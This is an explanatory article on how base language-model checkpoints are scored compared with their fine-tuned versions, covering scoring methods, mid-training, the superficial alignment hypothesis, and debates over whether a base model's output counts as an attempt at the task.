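# Scoring language models before fine-tuning: what base checkpoints show about capability

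## Base checkpoints, fine-tuning and how each is scored

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Developers build one in two broad phases. In pretraining, the network learns to predict how documents continue, using trillions of words from web pages, papers, code and other sources. The resulting weights are called the base checkpoint, or base model. In post-training, developers train the base model further to answer questions and follow instructions, which produces a tuned model. Chat assistants are tuned models, and most published benchmark scores are for tuned models.

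A fine-tuned model's score reflects both pretraining and post-training. Post-training can make a model worse at something the base checkpoint did well, and it can also raise a score by training the model on one kind of test. Scoring the base checkpoint seems a natural way to separate these effects, but the result depends heavily on the scoring method because a base checkpoint does not respond to test questions the way an assistant does.

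### Next-token prediction

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Pretraining adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next in the training text. To generate text, a program picks a token using these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again.

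The usual measure of success at this task is log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss. For a held-out text of $N$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$ it is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}).$$

If a model gives the three tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2, the negative logarithms are 0.69, 2.30 and 1.61, and the log-perplexity is their average, 1.54. A lower value is better. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, points out that this number measures prediction, not success at solving tasks.

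The pretraining objective does not reward answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows how two models continue the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base names George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida, online gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a tuned model, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops. A scorer that checks only for the right name would pass both replies, but one that also requires the reply to contain no unrelated text would pass only the second.

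### What post-training changes

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest of the common methods. Developers collect prompts paired with good responses and continue next-token training on them, using the pretraining loss but counting only the response tokens. The learning rate is also lower. Lambert reports that OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, had a peak learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining and 1 × 10⁻⁵ in SFT. Through SFT, a model learns to treat a prompt as a request, answer it and stop.

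In preference training, people or another model compare two whole responses to the same prompt and choose one. In the classic method, developers then train a second network, the reward model, to give each response a score $r$, such that the chosen response is preferred to the rejected one with probability $\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce responses with higher scores. Newer methods skip the reward model and learn from the pairs directly. Unlike SFT, preference training also shows the model what to avoid. Lambert associates it mainly with changes in style, along with a smaller gain in ability.

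Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) suits problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. The model makes several attempts at each problem, a program checks them, and training makes the correct attempts more likely. Supervised fine-tuning usually passes over its data once or twice, whereas RLVR may return to the same problems hundreds or thousands of times. If all the attempts at a problem succeed, or all fail, comparing them provides no training signal. Many developers therefore keep only problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time, so RLVR often starts with problems the model can already solve sometimes.

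That last point fits what Lambert calls the elicitation view of post-training, in which most of a model's potential is already in the base checkpoint and post-training draws it out. His example is OLMoE Instruct, a small open model whose average on popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48 between two versions, although the developers left most of the pretraining unchanged. But the score could also have risen because post-training taught the model something new, so the example doesn't settle the question. Lambert now expects the view to hold only for lighter recipes. DeepSeek R1, the model that made RLVR famous in early 2025, used about 5% of its compute for post-training. In a November 2026 talk, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, he shows an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis for Anthropic and OpenAI combined. Pretraining falls from 67% of their compute at the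 start of 2024 to 7% at the end of 2026, while post-training and reinforcement learning grow from 5% to 55%. Training on that scale may change more than a model's style.

All of these stages rely on a chat template, a fixed way of turning a conversation into a single sequence of tokens. The template wraps each message in special tokens that mark where it starts and ends and whether it comes from the system (background instructions from the developer), the user or the assistant. It ends by opening a new assistant message, which the model writes until it produces the end token.

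A base checkpoint may never have been trained on chat-format markers. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model from Alibaba, produced gibberish when given chat-formatted prompts. The study switched to plain prompts beginning "Answer the following question" for the base model and kept the chat format for the tuned one. On prompts about introspection, the rate for the word "experience" was 15% in the base model and 35% in the tuned model. The paper acknowledges that the difference in format accounts for an unknown part of that gap, and suggests a few-shot prompt in a matching format as a cleaner test. *As a Language Model* (2026) instead switches the chat template on and off to separate the effect of the weights from the effect of the format.

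### Why "base" is a blurred label

The two-phase description of training was always a simplification, and it has become less accurate because developers now commonly add a stage called mid-training, which continues next-token prediction on a smaller, selected body of text. According to *OctoThinker* (2025), the term reportedly comes from an OpenAI job advertisement of mid-2024, and the stage falls between pretraining and post-training in how much compute and data it uses. Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training*, describe its aim as strengthening chosen abilities, such as mathematics, coding and reasoning, without losing general competence. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term still has no standard definition. The data often include text already formatted as instructions and responses.

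*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), the report on the Allen Institute's successor to OLMo 2, gives the most detailed public record of such a mix. The team pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens and then mid-trained on 100 billion. About 14% of the mid-training tokens were synthetic questions and answers, 8% were written-out reasoning and 6% were instruction data. The instruction data included examples from the SFT set of Tülu 3, so the base checkpoint had already been trained on material made for fine-tuning. Some of the data targeted particular benchmarks. For each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, the team generated 100 similar ones. The team removed copies of benchmark questions from the mix but kept practice problems of the same kind.

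Ettinger and colleagues ran trial versions of mid-training with deliberately lopsided data mixes. A mix without mathematics, code or reasoning data produced a model that averaged 27.5 on their mathematics tests. A mix heavy in all three, but without question-answer or instruction data, produced one that averaged 60.8, though it scored several points lower on general knowledge. Either model could be called "base". In a narrower comparison, they removed only the reasoning and instruction data from one mix. The mathematics average was 48.7 with that data and 43.1 without it, and scores in every other category were also higher with it.

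The same team did find a reason to keep one element of post-training, the special tokens of a chat template, out of mid-training data. A model trained with those tokens emitted them during tests, and its score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, fell from 49.43 to 0. With ordinary text in place of the tokens, the score was 46.02. Most of the drop came from the step that extracts the answer from the output, so the zero is very weak evidence about the model's arithmetic, though someone who saw only the final score couldn't tell.

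Besides deliberate mid-training, the large amount of model-written text now on the web also blurs the distinction between base and tuned models. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) uses OpenAI's older davinci-002 as its main base model partly because nobody can rule out that newer ones, such as Llama or Mistral, were trained on other models' output. Some models also have no base checkpoint available to examine. Alibaba, for example, released Qwen 3 32B only in its tuned form.

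### Three ways to score an answer

The oldest method for scoring base models is to give the model a multiple-choice question and compare the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers, without having it write anything. In one version, the prompt lists the options with letters, and the tester compares the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the next token. In the other, the prompt contains only the question, and the tester computes the probability of each option's full text. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) call these the multiple-choice and cloze formulations in *OLMES*, a published standard for evaluating base models.

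Full-text scoring needs a correction, because a longer answer multiplies together more probabilities and so tends to come out lower. With $q$ for the question and $a$ for an answer, testers use one of four scores:

- no correction: $\ln P(a \mid q)$
- per token: $\ln P(a \mid q)$ divided by the number of tokens in $a$
- per character: $\ln P(a \mid q)$ divided by the number of characters in $a$
- pointwise mutual information (PMI): $\ln \big( P(a \mid q) / P(a \mid u) \big)$, where $u$ is the bare prompt "Answer:"

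The PMI score asks how much the question raised the probability of the answer, which helps when the right answer is an unusual phrase.

In the second method, the model generates text from a few-shot prompt. The tester gives the model several solved examples followed by the new question, and the model continues the text. A program then searches the continuation for an answer. This method suits base models because the examples convey the task without any instruction. The examples may also include a chain of thought, which is reasoning written out before the answer.

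In the third method, the tester puts the question into a chat template, often with an instruction to end the answer with a fixed phrase. The model generates a response, and a program searches it for that phrase. This method is the closest to how people use a tuned model.

This example uses an imaginary base checkpoint and the question "Which gas do plants take in for photosynthesis?" All the probabilities below are invented. The PMI column assumes that the bare prompt gives the four answers probabilities of 0.001, 0.0002, 0.0005 and 0.0002. The character counts include the space before each answer, as OLMES requires.

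| Option | Probability of the letter | Probability of the full text | Log-probability per character | PMI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. oxygen | **0.30** | **0.20** | −0.23 | 5.3 |
| B. carbon dioxide (correct) | 0.26 | 0.16 | **−0.12** | **6.7** |
| C. nitrogen | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.39 | 4.1 |
| D. helium | 0.18 | 0.002 | −0.89 | 2.3 |

By letter, the model is wrong. By uncorrected full text it is wrong again, and by either of the two corrected scores it is right. The corrected scores do not mean that the model would write "carbon dioxide", though. If it simply continued the same prompt, "oxygen" would still be the more frequent answer of the two. (Some of the missing probability may sit on "CO2", which full-text scoring ignores.)

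When a model generates its answer, the same weights can be scored as right or wrong depending on the prompt. Suppose that after five solved examples with written-out reasoning, 70% of the model's continuations explain that plants absorb carbon dioxide and end on B, the correct answer. A single run will probably count as correct. Now suppose that in the chat template, 90% of its outputs contain no answer that the program can find, 5% end on A and 5% end on B. A single run will almost certainly count as wrong.

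Real models' scores also depend on whether they are scored by letter or by full text. Gu and colleagues scored 15 base models both ways. On ARC-Challenge, a set of hard grade-school science questions, the eight weakest scored near chance by letter but above chance by full text. The strongest, Llama3-70B, scored 93.7% by letter and 69.0% by full text. The team also followed one 7-billion-parameter model through its pretraining. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, its letter score stayed at chance until about 400 billion tokens and then overtook its full-text score. That gain was, at least in part, skill with lettered options. The choice among the four corrections mattered far less. The one the team recommends for each dataset came within about a point of the best.

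Published comparisons can also change with the scoring method. Gu and colleagues found that Llama2-13B and Llama3-8B scored 59.4 and 60.2 on ARC-Challenge on a leaderboard that used full-text scoring. In figures from Meta, which scored by letter, they had 67.6 and 78.6. OLMES is meant to remove this ambiguity. It fixes the wording of each prompt, supplies five hand-picked examples per task, prescribes a correction for each dataset, and scores every model both by letter and by full text, keeping the better result. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) also applies the suite to generated answers, using few-shot prompts there too.

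There is no equally settled rule for comparing a base checkpoint with its tuned version. According to Lambert, probability scoring is more common for base models and scoring generated answers is standard for tuned ones, so two published scores from the same model family often reflect different scoring methods as well as different weights.

When testers generate several answers to each problem, they often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct.

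### What "capability" can mean

The imaginary checkpoint fails in the chat template but mostly succeeds when given five examples, so whether it "can" answer the question depends on which meaning of "can" we use.

A model's capability may mean what it does by default, in the format and with the settings an ordinary user would meet. It may mean what the model does when well prompted, with its weights unchanged and the tester free to choose the wording, the examples and the number of attempts. Or it may mean what the model could do after a little training. A few hundred SFT examples in the chat template might be enough to make the imaginary checkpoint answer correctly in that template, and if so, it was in some sense already capable of doing so.

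Safety testers have to assess a model as released separately from fine-tuned versions of it, because an attacker may have the means to fine-tune the model that an ordinary user lacks. OpenAI's *gpt oss*, the safety report on the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, reports that the default model fell short of the company's "High" capability thresholds for biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement risks. It separately considers whether an attacker could reach the threshold in biology and chemistry or in cyber by fine-tuning the model. OpenAI fine-tuned its own versions to test this and concluded that they still fell short.

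The third meaning is imprecise because it doesn't define "a little". Enough training can teach a model new abilities, and there is no agreed amount of data or compute beyond which training counts as teaching rather than drawing out abilities the model already had. The second meaning has a milder form of the same problem, since a model may fail only because nobody has found the right prompt.

A tuned score can mislead in two ways. The first is by *hiding* capability, which means that the tuned model scores below what the base checkpoint can be shown to do. Suspecting that the base model could do better under some untried prompt is not enough. The comparison must also be fair. For example, setting the base checkpoint's best result from six prompts against a single chat score from the tuned model favors the base checkpoint, because it had more chances to score well.

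A tuned score *exaggerates* capability when it rises by more than the ability it is taken to measure. Suppose SFT teaches the imaginary checkpoint to handle lettered options, and its answer to the photosynthesis question changes from A to B. The improvement is real and useful to anyone who wants lettered answers, but it is no evidence that the model has learned any botany, because the corrected full-text scores already favoured carbon dioxide.

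To detect an exaggerated score, a tester needs a second measure of the same ability, preferably one that the developers did not work towards. Base checkpoints need this check as much as tuned ones. Ettinger and colleagues held back four benchmarks until release, including DeepMind Math. From the 7-billion-parameter base model of OLMo 2 to that of Olmo 3, the score on MATH, which the mid-training data had targeted, rose from 19.1 to 40.0, while the score on DeepMind Math rose from 16.2 to 23.7. The DeepMind Math result shows that mathematical ability improved on a test the developers had not used to make their decisions. The smaller gain is also a reason not to read the doubled MATH score as doubled ability, although it does not prove that the MATH gain is inflated, because the two tests differ in content and difficulty.

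## Can a base model's output count as an attempt at the task?

Marking a base checkpoint's wrong answer as an error assumes that the output was an attempt to answer correctly. But a base checkpoint has learned to continue documents, and a document can continue in many ways after a question. People who score base models anyway usually accept some version of the elicitation view, which holds that post-training mostly draws out capabilities the base model already has.

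### The superficial alignment hypothesis

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) contains the best-known statement of this view, the "superficial alignment hypothesis". According to the hypothesis, a model gains almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and alignment (meaning post-training) then teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". Pretraining text contains many ways of responding to a question, and on this view post-training mainly selects the helpful assistant's way.

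To test the idea, the team made LIMA by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMa 65B on only 1,000 examples, without any reinforcement learning. They took 750 examples from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, wrote 200 themselves and drew 50 from an existing dataset. Crowd workers then compared LIMA's responses to 300 test prompts with those of other models. The workers judged LIMA's response equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, and in 65% of comparisons with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback. They also tended to prefer LIMA to a model the team had fine-tuned from the same base checkpoint on 52,000 examples.

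A thousand examples seem too few to teach a model most of what LIMA could do, so most of it presumably came from pretraining. This inference is reasonable, but it supports base scoring only indirectly, because Zhou and colleagues tested a tuned model. Even if the hypothesis is true, prompting the base checkpoint may be a poor way to measure what it contains. The study's main test also measured which response people preferred, and people can prefer a response that is wrong.

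### Later tests of the hypothesis

In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) measured accuracy instead. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, instruction following or multi-step question answering. Accuracy kept rising with the number of examples $D$, roughly in proportion to $D^{1/b}$, where $b$ is a fitted constant.

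They also trained two versions of Llama 3 8B, one on LIMA's 1,000 general examples and the other on 1,000 problems from the GSM8K training set. The LIMA model scored 14.7% on the GSM8K test and the GSM8K model scored 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their responses to the same problems, it preferred the LIMA model's in 84.4% of cases and the GSM8K model's in 0.24%. A preference test can evidently fail to detect a large difference in accuracy.

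GPT-4o also sorted the models' wrong answers by type of error. Formatting errors had mostly disappeared after 100 training examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors kept falling as the training set grew. Raghavendra and colleagues call the hypothesis an over-simplification at best. But training on GSM8K problems is training on the test task, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with that kind of problem.

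*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) reached a similar conclusion by isolating the part of post-training that changing only the model's output layer can reproduce. That part alone made a base model safer and less toxic, but the model still did worse than the fully post-trained one on grade-school mathematics and on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

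Part of this disagreement is about what "superficial" means. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose a definition based on the length of computer programs. Let $T$ be a task, $\delta$ a target score and $\theta$ the weights of a model. The complexity of the task, given the model, is

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\, \mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta \,\},$$

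the length in bits of the shortest program $P$ that reaches the target when it can use the model. The program may contain a prompt, some compressed training data or a set of adjustments to the weights. The hypothesis then becomes the claim that many tasks which would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one once a pretrained model is available.

Without adaptation, the pretrained models in this study scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A 4,358-bit program (about 545 bytes) raised Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%. A 151-kilobyte program raised it to 78.4%, and much larger programs hardly improved on that. In reply to Raghavendra and colleagues, Vergara-Browne and colleagues use these figures to argue that a small program can take a model to a high score even if reaching its highest score takes a far larger one. They also see no reason to limit "superficial" to what a new output layer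 can achieve, since that method produced neither short programs nor high scores on GSM8K.

Their definition provides a unit for measuring what a model could do "after a little training", but it doesn't set a cut-off for how much counts as a little. Their figures are only upper limits, because nobody can compute the shortest possible program. The figures include the length of the finished program but not the labelled data used to find it, so a tester without such data might never find the 545-byte program.

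The results for SmolLM3, an open 3-billion-parameter model, are less favourable to the hypothesis. The team needed a program of about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of the model itself, to get the base checkpoint to its best GSM8K score of 58.4%. It's hard to say that a program that large only drew out an ability the model already had. The tuned version reached 82.8% and gained little from programs longer than about a kilobyte. Its developers had included GSM8K training data in post-training, which may explain part of the difference.

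How much post-training adds may also depend on the stage. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026), a study of the small model OLMo-2-1B, found that a minimal round of SFT was enough to teach the form of an answer, and that reasoning improved during the reinforcement learning that followed.

These studies support the weaker half of the hypothesis, that pretraining supplies much of what a tuned model uses and that a small addition can sometimes make it usable. The claim that post-training adds almost nothing but style looks wrong for mathematics.

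### Likely text and correct text

In *Position*, Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) make the main objection to base scoring, or at least to using it to assess reasoning. They argue that pretraining rewards likely text, whether or not it is correct. This objection holds even if pretraining teaches a great deal.

Suppose a textbook prints a multiple-choice question, gives C as the answer and then explains why C is a common mistake. A base checkpoint that continues a question in the same way is doing what it was pretrained to do. The usual scoring program extracts the letter C, ignores the explanation and records an error. Such passages exist in good training data. In the pretraining mix for OLMo 2, Chan and colleagues found one text that works through a common mistake about supply and demand, and another that derives a wrong solution to a problem in Bayesian inference.

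They compare scoring a base model to testing a tumour classifier on whether it can tell a patient's gender. If the classifier does worse at this for older patients, that doesn't show that a classifier trained to predict gender would have the same bias, because nobody trained the tumour classifier for that task and any success it has is incidental.

Their case study tries to show how reasoning could be incidental in a language model. It uses two circuits, which are small groups of components inside a model that together carry out one operation. Interpretability researchers had found both in earlier work:

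- The indirect object identification circuit completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a bottle to" with "Mary". It finds the names in the text, suppresses the one that has already been repeated and outputs the other.
- An induction head copies what followed a word last time. If "Harry Potter" has appeared once, then the next "Harry" makes "Potter" more likely.

Chan and colleagues imagine a model that consists of only these two circuits. They give it two premises followed by "Therefore,". The first circuit picks the name that has appeared only once, and the second copies the words that followed that name.

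| First premise | Second premise | Output | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. | Ann had lunch. | Sam made dinner. | Yes |
| Either Ann had lunch, or Sam made dinner. | Ann did not have lunch. | Sam made dinner. | Yes |
| Ann had lunch and Sam made dinner. | Ann had lunch. | Sam made dinner. | Yes |
| Ann had lunch if and only if Sam made dinner. | Ann had lunch. | Sam made dinner. | Yes |
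| If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. | Sam made dinner. | Ann had lunch. | No |
| Either Ann had lunch, or Sam made dinner. | Sam made dinner. | Ann had lunch. | No |

The model produced every row by the same copying. It would therefore be wrong to credit it with propositional logic because of the first four rows, or to say that it committed the fallacy of affirming the consequent in the fifth (Sam may have made dinner for some other reason).

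The team then looked for this pattern in 13 real base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They wrote 7,600 prompts in the form of the first row and 7,600 in the form of the fifth, and counted how often each model's output began with exactly the sentence that copying would produce. Most models produced that sentence for the large majority of prompts of both kinds.

This is good evidence that the models' conclusions don't track validity on these prompts, but weaker evidence about the cause. The experiment did not check whether the two circuits produced the outputs, and a model that had learned to reason fallaciously from "if" would produce the same ones. The team also didn't run any tuned models, so the results can't show that the pattern is specific to base checkpoints. A few models, notably Gemma 3 1B, did not fit the pattern. Chan and colleagues found garbled copies in these models'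 outputs, such as "Ann had dinner", which they take as further support.

A better test would use prompts on which copying and logic give opposite answers. Given the prompt "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Sam did not make dinner. Therefore,", the imaginary model outputs "Ann had lunch", although the valid conclusion is that she did not.

Chan and colleagues conclude that testers cannot treat a base model's output as an attempt at a correct answer, and so cannot tell whether the model reasoned badly or did not attempt the task. They call this the instruction-following confound. They also conclude that limitations, biases and mechanisms found in base models may not carry over to tuned models. They recommend that research on reasoning prioritize tuned models.

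The strength of the argument depends on how much pretraining differs from SFT. Both reward likely text, but, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge, SFT examples are chosen to show only successful responses, and the chat template marks where such a response should begin. Mid-training on curated questions and answers makes this distinction less clear. Chan and colleagues reply that pretraining data still doesn't exclude faulty reasoning. That is true, but it makes the difference one of degree rather than kind.

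Post-training doesn't always reward correctness either. In the GSM8K comparison by Raghavendra and colleagues, GPT-4o overwhelmingly preferred the less accurate model, so preference training with that judge would have rewarded the wrong answers. Of the common methods, RLVR most clearly rewards correctness.

### Whether examples supply the missing goal

A few-shot prompt seems to solve the textbook problem. In a document where five questions are followed by correct answers, a deliberate mistake on the sixth would be odd. If a base checkpoint has learned what documents are like, it will probably continue with another correct answer, or at least its best approximation to one.

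Chan and colleagues accept this in theory but say that the method often fails in practice. A model may pick up only surface features of the examples, such as their format or how often each letter is the answer, and produce output that looks like an answer but depends little on the question. Examples therefore make deliberate mistakes less likely, but they don't rule out empty imitation, which is also not an attempt at the task.

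*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) goes further and briefly trains every model on the benchmark's questions, without their answers, before comparing scores. The reasoning is that base models may do badly because they have seen little of that kind of task. This makes the comparison fairer, but the training changes the weights, so the score no longer measures the base checkpoint.

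Chan and colleagues don't object to such techniques, which they see as possible controls for the confound, but they demand that researchers show the control worked. That is a much milder position than refusing to test base models at all, and it seems right.

### Failures and successes

The objection does not weaken all base scores equally. Suppose a share $a$ of a model's outputs are attempts, and a share $c$ of those attempts are correct. Of the remaining outputs, a share $g$ happen to match the right answer anyway. The score is then

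$$s = ac + (1-a)g, \qquad \text{so} \qquad c - s = \frac{1-a}{a}\,(s-g).$$

On mathematics problems with free-form numerical answers, $g$ is close to zero. If the model scores 40% and half its outputs are attempts, then 80% of its attempts were correct. With four lettered options and $g$ at 25%, the same score implies 55%. In both cases the score *understates* how well the model does when it attempts the task, and this holds whenever $s$ is above $g$. (The figure applies only to the questions it attempted, which may be the easier ones.)

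If a model rarely attempts the task, it can score low at almost any level of ability. A high score on hard problems with open answers is difficult to explain without ability, unless outputs that aren't attempts tend to be correct anyway. For example, the imaginary two-circuit model scores 100% on the first four rows of the table without attempting any logic. Contamination has a similar effect, since a model can recite answers it has memorised.

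*The LALA Benchmark* (2026) tests literary and linguistic analysis. Human graders gave DeepSeek V3 Base 2.7% and the tuned DeepSeek V3 40.5%. The base model returned an answer to every question, but its answers rarely contained the analysis the question asked for. Prompts and output limits also differed between the two models. The paper concludes that the tuned model had substantially greater "linguistic competency". The scores show that the tuned model was far better at producing what the graders wanted, but they are very weak evidence of how well the base model can analyse a text.

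Base models demonstrably fail some tasks for reasons other than missing knowledge. Raghavendra and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B about 100 news events from after its pretraining cutoff. The base model scored 8% on direct questions. A version fine-tuned on multi-step question answering scored 32%, although its fine-tuning data didn't cover events after the cutoff either. The gain must have come from making better use of what the model already knew, or from better guessing. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) reports that fixing just the first two tokens of Olmo 3 7B's response raised its score on a set of math competition problems from 42% to 78%.

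In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to tell true statements from false ones. For statements containing a negation, the probes were perfect or nearly perfect in every model. Several base models nevertheless answered poorly when asked whether the statements were true, and post-training corrected their answers. This shows that the wrong answers were not due to missing information. It doesn't prove that the base models could have answered correctly under another prompt, because a probe can pick up information that the model never uses.

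### Carrying findings over to tuned models

Laubrock's other main experiment is relevant to whether findings about base models hold for tuned ones. He asked six base models and their tuned versions whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. Probes and simple word statistics separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers did not. On average, post-training made the answers worse.

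Laubrock measured the answers with $d'$, a score for how well a judge separates two classes. Zero means no separation, and a negative value means the judge tends to order them the wrong way round. For Apertus, an open model, $d'$ on a set of textbook summaries was 0.43 in the base checkpoint and −0.04 after SFT. Laubrock then ran the SFT model while replacing some of its internal states, halfway through the network, with those of the base checkpoint. Replacing the states for the text itself left $d'$ near zero, at −0.11, while replacing the states for the question that followed the text raised it to 0.41. At that depth, SFT had changed how the model used the text to answer the question, not how it represented the text. In earlier layers this distinction was less clear, and in Apertus the representation of the text also played a part.

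Post-training thus corrected one judgment and made another worse, which supports Chan and colleagues' second conclusion. A tester who finds a systematic error in a base checkpoint can't assume that the tuned model will make the same error, or that it will make fewer errors overall.

Rankings may carry over better than particular errors. When Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned different base models on the same data, the models that started out ahead stayed ahead. Chan and colleagues also accept that base scores are useful for predicting how a model will do after post-training. They may be too pessimistic about mechanisms, since Laubrock cites earlier work in which fine-tuning tended to strengthen existing mechanisms rather than create new ones. Still, only a test on the tuned model can show whether a given circuit survived.

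### What "trying" means for a base model

Philosophers have long discussed a conditional analysis of ability, on which a person can do something when they would do it if they tried. Some have adapted this analysis to machine-learning models. In their version, a model has a capability if, under some conditions (a prompt, a sampling method and so on), it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries". A model tries, in this sense, when its output is best explained as directed at the task, which implies no wish or intention.

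Under the account's behavioural test, an output counts as directed at a task if it changes when the tester alters something that matters to the task and stays the same when the tester alters something that doesn't. For "What is 41 + 17?", changing 17 to 18 should change the answer, but asking for "the sum of 41 and 17" should not. The tester then discards the outputs that fail the test and measures how often the rest are correct. The more outputs the tester discards, the less informative the result. The tester must also specify the test in advance, because otherwise it is too easy to excuse every wrong answer as a non-attempt.

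The two-circuit model fails this test. If we change "if … then" to "either … or" in the first row of the table and keep the second premise the same, "Sam made dinner" no longer follows, because Ann's lunch already satisfies the first premise. The model still outputs "Sam made dinner". Copying best explains this output, so neither the model's correct conclusions nor its fallacies are evidence about whether it has a capability for logic.

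On this account, whether a base model is trying depends on the prompt as well as the weights. So Chan and colleagues' first conclusion holds for a base model under a given prompt, but not for base models in general. It also follows that few-shot examples mainly make the model more likely to attempt the task, while chain of thought mainly makes an attempt more likely to succeed.

The account also implies that a fair comparison can give each model the prompt that works best for it, as long as the tester searches equally hard for each model's prompt. This is because the same prompt can hinder one model more than another.

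The behavioural test can still misclassify outputs that imitate a textbook. A base checkpoint might continue an addition problem by depicting a pupil who always forgets to carry. Its wrong answers will change with the numbers but not with the wording of the question, so they pass as attempts at addition. Defenders of the account accept that behaviour alone can't always settle what an output is directed at, and that testers may need to examine the model's internal states. A simpler check in this case is to let the model keep writing after it has given its answer. If the next sentence explains the pupil's mistake, the answer was not an attempt at the addition problem.

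## The same test before and after fine-tuning

A paired test runs the same benchmark on a base checkpoint and on the tuned model made from it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4 on a set of exams. Both models share an architecture and pretraining, so apart from chance, a difference between their scores must come from post-training or from how the tester measured them. Few published comparisons rule out measurement as the cause.

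The results also disagree. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) tests what models know about the statistics of real populations. On 94 of its tasks, the tuned version did at least as well as its base checkpoint in every model family. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), neither version of Qwen3 did better overall. The base models were slightly better at choosing "a" or "an" to fit a word still to come, while the tuned models were much better at choosing "is" or "are" to agree with a number they had to work out. The base models could do the arithmetic, since they gave the right number even after the testers had supplied the wrong verb. The paper attributes the difference to the first task being closer to pretraining text and the second involving mathematics, which instruction tuning emphasises.

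### Eight pairs on four benchmarks

The largest recent comparison, *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026), goes further and reports that base models often score higher than instruction-tuned ones. It tested eight pairs of models, with 0.6 billion to 1 trillion parameters, on GSM8K, Math-500 (500 problems from MATH), MedCalc (about 1,000 clinical calculations, such as drug doses and risk scores) and Math-Perturb Hard (279 existing problems altered so that the familiar solution no longer works). A model got credit for a problem if any of 20 attempts was right (pass@20).

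The table gives the tuned model's score minus the base model's, in percentage points. A negative number means that the base model did better.

| Pair | GSM8K, no examples | GSM8K, eight examples | Math-500, standard grader | Math-500, Math-Verify | MedCalc, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | −1.7 | +2.6 | +3.0 | +5.2 | −12.3 |
| SmolLM-3B | −14.5 | −3.2 | +14.2 | +11.6 | −22.6 |
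| Llama3-3B | +5.2 | +7.4 | +38.2 | +30.6 | −33.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | −29.7 | +3.1 | −12.4 | 0.0 | +4.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | −30.7 | +1.2 | −10.8 | −0.8 | −9.9 |
| Llama3-70B | −32.7 | −3.9 | +7.2 | +3.6 | −6.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | −26.7 | −1.3 | +5.4 | +3.4 | +2.8 |
| Kimi K2 | −31.2 | −2.1 | +0.4 | −0.4 | −6.1 |

Without examples in the prompt, the base version of Llama3-70B solved 90.8% of GSM8K problems and the tuned version solved 58.2%. The five largest tuned models all scored at least 26 points below their base checkpoints in this setting. With eight solved examples in the prompt, the tuned Llama3-70B reached 91.5%, and the gap almost closed in every large pair. Munjal and colleagues take this as a sign that tuned models rely on particular prompting patterns "rather than intrinsic reasoning".

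A simpler explanation is that the test without examples failed to measure the tuned models' ability. The tuned Qwen3-0.6B scored 84.8% on it, while the tuned Kimi K2, more than a thousand times larger, scored 67.6%. Kimi K2 is very unlikely to be the weaker of the two at grade-school word problems, and it scored 95.8% when given eight examples. The prompts also differed between tuned and base models. Tuned models had to return their reasoning and answer in a JSON object, which has strict formatting rules. Base models wrote freely, and a separate small model, Qwen3-0.6B, then extracted the answer. The team checked some Math-500 outputs by hand but reports no such check for GSM8K, so readers can't tell how many of the tuned models' wrong answers came from faulty reasoning.

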